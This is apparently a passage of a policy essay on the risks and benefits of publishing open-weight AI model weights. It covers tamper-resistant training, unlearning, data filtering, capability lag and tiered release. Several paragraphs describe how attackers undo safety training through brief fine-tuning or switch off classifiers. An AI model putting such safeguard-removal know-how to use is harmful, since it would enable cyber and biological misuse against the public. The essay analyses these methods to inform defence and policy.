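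Open-weight models also make users less dependent on a supplier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that a provider can't change or discontinue a model that users run themselves. Anthropic, by contrast, was able to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Open-weight models are often cheaper as well. AISI calculated that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on cybersecurity tasks that both models solved reliably.

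Researchers need the weights to study how a model computes its answers, which they can't do through a chat window. Some of AISI's work on model transparency depends on this access. People can also adapt open-weight models to languages and professions that large developers neglect.

Users still have to arrange their own protection from prompt injection.

### Protections built into the weights

A protection can survive publication only if it is part of the weights. Researchers measure its strength by how much further training it withstands. They often count this training in steps, each of which slightly adjusts the weights after the model processes a small batch of examples.

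One approach is to alter a model that has already learned dangerous material. "Unlearning" tries to erase the knowledge, and tamper-resistant training tries to make the change hard to undo. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone the best safety training and unlearning within dozens of steps of further training. Developers often claim their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but in other researchers' attacks even the best lasted only several hundred steps. Methods that withstand repeated retraining tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

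*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that defences designed to resist retraining remain brittle.

The other approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. This has given the most durable protection so far. Models trained on filtered data knew much less about biological threats, and some withstood thousands of steps of training intended to restore the knowledge. One filtering method used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also discarded many harmless documents.

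Filtering doesn't always work. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which it was ineffective for gpt-oss, and say that developers publish too little about their filtering to allow precise comparisons. Filtering seems to work best when a developer removes a whole scientific field, and less well for niche topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. Cybersecurity may be the hardest case, because a model that has learned nothing about attacks would probably be poor at defence.

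A model can also help with topics missing from its training data. In one experiment, a model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. A closed model's classifier might catch that exchange, but the user of an open-weight model can switch the classifier off. It is still unclear how much worse a model trained without the relevant material, but given a search engine, performs on difficult tasks than a model trained with it.

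Even thousands of steps may not be much of a barrier. Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack could take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data might be harder, but nobody has established how much harder. These protections can stop casual misuse and make deliberate misuse harder, but so far they can't replace control of the weights.

Few developers report testing what their models can do after someone has tampered with them. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten of the most popular open-weight models released in 2025, one from each developer. Six developers mentioned filtering or selecting training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Only OpenAI reported retraining its model, gpt-oss, for harmful tasks before release to see how dangerous it could become.

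A developer may do more than it reports. But even published tests are hard to compare, because researchers choose different attacks and metrics. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this with a common set of tests, and has applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models.

### The case for openness

People who favour publishing weights usually rely on some or all of these premises:

1. Secrecy is weak security.
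2. Defenders gain more from open models than attackers do.
3. Closed models concentrate power in a few companies.
4. Similar models are already available, so one more adds little risk.

The premise about secrecy comes from a sound rule in security engineering that a system should remain secure even if attackers know how it works. The rule supports publishing a classifier's design so that outsiders can find its flaws, but it doesn't support publishing everything. Cryptographers publish their algorithms but keep their keys secret, and a model's weights are closer to a key than to an algorithm, because anyone who has them has the model's capabilities.

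Clem Delangue, who leads Hugging Face, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

Both arguments have merit, and whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on how quickly defenders can act. A small hospital may take months to install an update, even after someone else has written it. Defenders are even less likely to be able to act quickly in biology, because a software update can't protect the public from a new pathogen.

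The premise about power is stronger. The Fable 5 suspension showed that one government order to one company can cut off customers around the world within hours. Open-weight models give those customers an alternative that nobody can switch off. But training a leading model is so expensive that only a few companies can publish one, and most of the popular open-weight models are Chinese. Those companies could stop publishing new models, though they couldn't take back the ones already released.

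Commercial interests affect both sides of this argument. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that most of the companies backing an open letter against regulating open-weight models have business interests in such models. It also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI, which had signed the letter, and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, which compete with theirs at lower prices.

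OpenAI used an argument from marginal risk for gpt-oss, which is that releasing a model adds little danger if similar models already exist. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that OpenAI concluded from its tests that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. The marginal-risk argument is a good reason to publish one particular model if the baseline is right.

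Comparing a new model's risk only with that of earlier releases is a poor basis for publishing every model. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk add up over successive releases. If each of ten releases raises risk by 5 per cent over the one before, the total risk rises by 63 per cent, even though every developer could truthfully say that its own model added little.

### The comparison with open-source software

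Much of the case for openness draws on the success of open-source software, whose code anyone can read. When someone finds a flaw, the maintainers publish a fix and everyone can install it. Open-weight models differ in two ways.

Nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads code to see what it does. Researchers can learn valuable things by testing a model and studying its internals, but they usually can't see how it came to behave as it does. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code.

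If the developer of an open-weight model publishes a new version with better refusals, attackers can keep the old one, and they have no reason to switch. Ordinary software is different because the people who run it are usually the potential victims of its flaws, so they have a reason to install the fix.

The comparison works better for flaws that harm the model's own user. A company whose assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection will want a more resistant version. But the developer can't install it for the company, which may also have to redo any adaptations it made to the old version.

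Open-weight models may also make ordinary software harder to protect. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Publishing a fix can therefore help attackers until users receive it, and cheap, capable models increase that risk.

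### The case for restriction

The case for restricting release is that nobody can withdraw a model once it is published, and its developers can't see when it is misused. If models keep becoming more capable, somebody will eventually publish one that can help cause severe harm.

Releasing a model's weights can't be undone, but that alone doesn't justify a restriction, since publishing a novel can't be undone either. Irreversibility matters when the possible harm is large and nobody knows how likely it is. A developer that waits can still publish later, so irreversibility is a good argument for delay but a weaker one for a permanent ban.

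The evidence is hard to interpret because misuse is hard to see. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but argued that this was not evidence of safety. The absence of such misuse is at least weak evidence that the models of the time were safe, since a catastrophe would be hard to miss. We can infer little from it about more capable models.

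The cost of running a large model offers some protection. Tse and colleagues think well-resourced groups will account for most misuse of the largest open-weight models, because retraining and running them takes expertise and a lot of computing power. That protection is temporary. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of leading models within a year or less. People can also rent access to a large open-weight model from a hosting company, although the host can monitor how they use it.

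A restriction also achieves little if another developer publishes an equally capable model. This is the main weakness of the case for restriction, so the capability gap between open and closed models matters.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Researchers estimate the lag by finding the earliest closed model that performed about as well as a new open-weight one, then counting the months between their releases.

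| Source | What it measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, internal tests | Cybersecurity, models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

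AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open-weight models' abilities.

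The two organisations use different tests, so the table doesn't show that the cybersecurity lag grew between July and October. The figures fairly consistently put the lag between four and seven months in 2026.

Open-weight models can trail closed ones by only a short time and still be much less capable. AISI recorded some of its biggest jumps in cybersecurity ability in April 2026, from the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warns that it can't predict from its figures whether open-weight models will match those jumps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest leading models. It was still the best open-weight model at cybersecurity so far, and its safeguards did not block requests for attacks, according to The Decoder.

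Strong guardrails and secure weights can keep a closed model's new capability from spreading freely only until open-weight models catch up, which takes about six months if they stay that far behind. Defenders who get the closed model two months before its public release have eight months to find and repair flaws. That is useful for a browser or an operating system, but less so for factory equipment that owners rarely update.

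Once an open-weight model matches a developer's older closed models, the developer has good reason to relax the guardrails on those older models for defensive work while continuing to guard the newest. This reasoning is less reassuring in biology, where six months is too short to put most new defences in place. Governments there need protections that don't depend on the model, such as the DNA-order screening that Özcan and colleagues recommend.

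### Where policy stands

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor open-weight models for signs of danger rather than restrict them. That advice is now dated. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded the executive order that called for it, and today's models are far more capable than those of 2024.

In August 2026 the White House told developers that its voluntary safety tests would not cover open-weight models, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CNN reports that the exemption applies "at least for now". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory reviews of both open-weight and closed models, while National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI.

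The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a review before release matters most for a model that nobody can withdraw. The exemption may change little, since the programme is voluntary and Chinese developers might not have taken part anyway. Governments can also test these models without the developer's help. The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights.

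The United States has not banned Chinese open-weight models in general. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) describes the policy in place as of mid-October, a mix of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors. A ban could stop law-abiding companies from using a model, but it wouldn't remove copies from criminals' computers. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

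The EU's rules cover open-weight models that pose systemic risk. Their developers must evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. Someone who significantly modifies a model can become its legal provider and take on a provider's duties. Tse and colleagues note that it remains unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies a published model for harmful purposes.

### Releasing models by tiers

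Developers don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Tse and colleagues propose three zones.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after others modify the model | Publishes the weights with documentation |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra measures | Releases in stages, or limits access to vetted users or a hosted service |
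| Red | Crosses a limit, for example on cyberattacks or biological threats | Suspends or postpones release |

They recommend stricter capability limits for open-weight models than for closed ones, because users can remove safeguards that sit outside the weights. They also want developers to judge a model by what it could do after a skilled attacker has tampered with it. This is the right test, since a model that refuses every dangerous request on the day of release may answer them all a week later.

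Z.ai, which wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, has an obvious conflict of interest because it develops open-weight models. The framework also leaves the developer to decide a model's zone by "holistic judgment" instead of fixed tests. Özcan and colleagues want common standards because one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

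Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing dual-use risks. It first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access through a hosted service, and finally published the weights. This gave some defenders a head start, but it didn't keep the model's abilities from attackers for long, as the Firefox results show. Staging is useful if somebody repairs flaws in the meantime and the developer is willing to cancel the last stage.

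Letting only approved users download the weights is riskier than it sounds. Suppose 200 organisations receive a copy and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63 per cent

The weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023. Developers can avoid this kind of leak by offering access through a server they control, but users then lose much of the privacy and independence that draws them to open weights.

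Tiers should also be based on a better comparison, between an open-weight model and what attackers can already use, which includes other open-weight models and closed ones that are easy to jailbreak. Tse and colleagues use the closed frontier as the baseline instead. They would apply the strictest checks to open-weight models that exceed it and lighter ones to models well below it. This spares small developers a pointless burden, but as the closed frontier advances, a model well below it may still be dangerous, and the open model lacks the guardrails that closed ones have.

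By that comparison, most open-weight models can be released in full immediately, because they add little to what is already available. The difficult cases are models that would be the first to offer a dangerous capability without working guardrails. For cybersecurity, a developer could hold back the weights while defenders use a hosted version to find and repair flaws. Waiting a few months achieves less in biology, so the developer should filter the training data, and keep the weights closed if tests still show a serious danger after the model has been tampered with.
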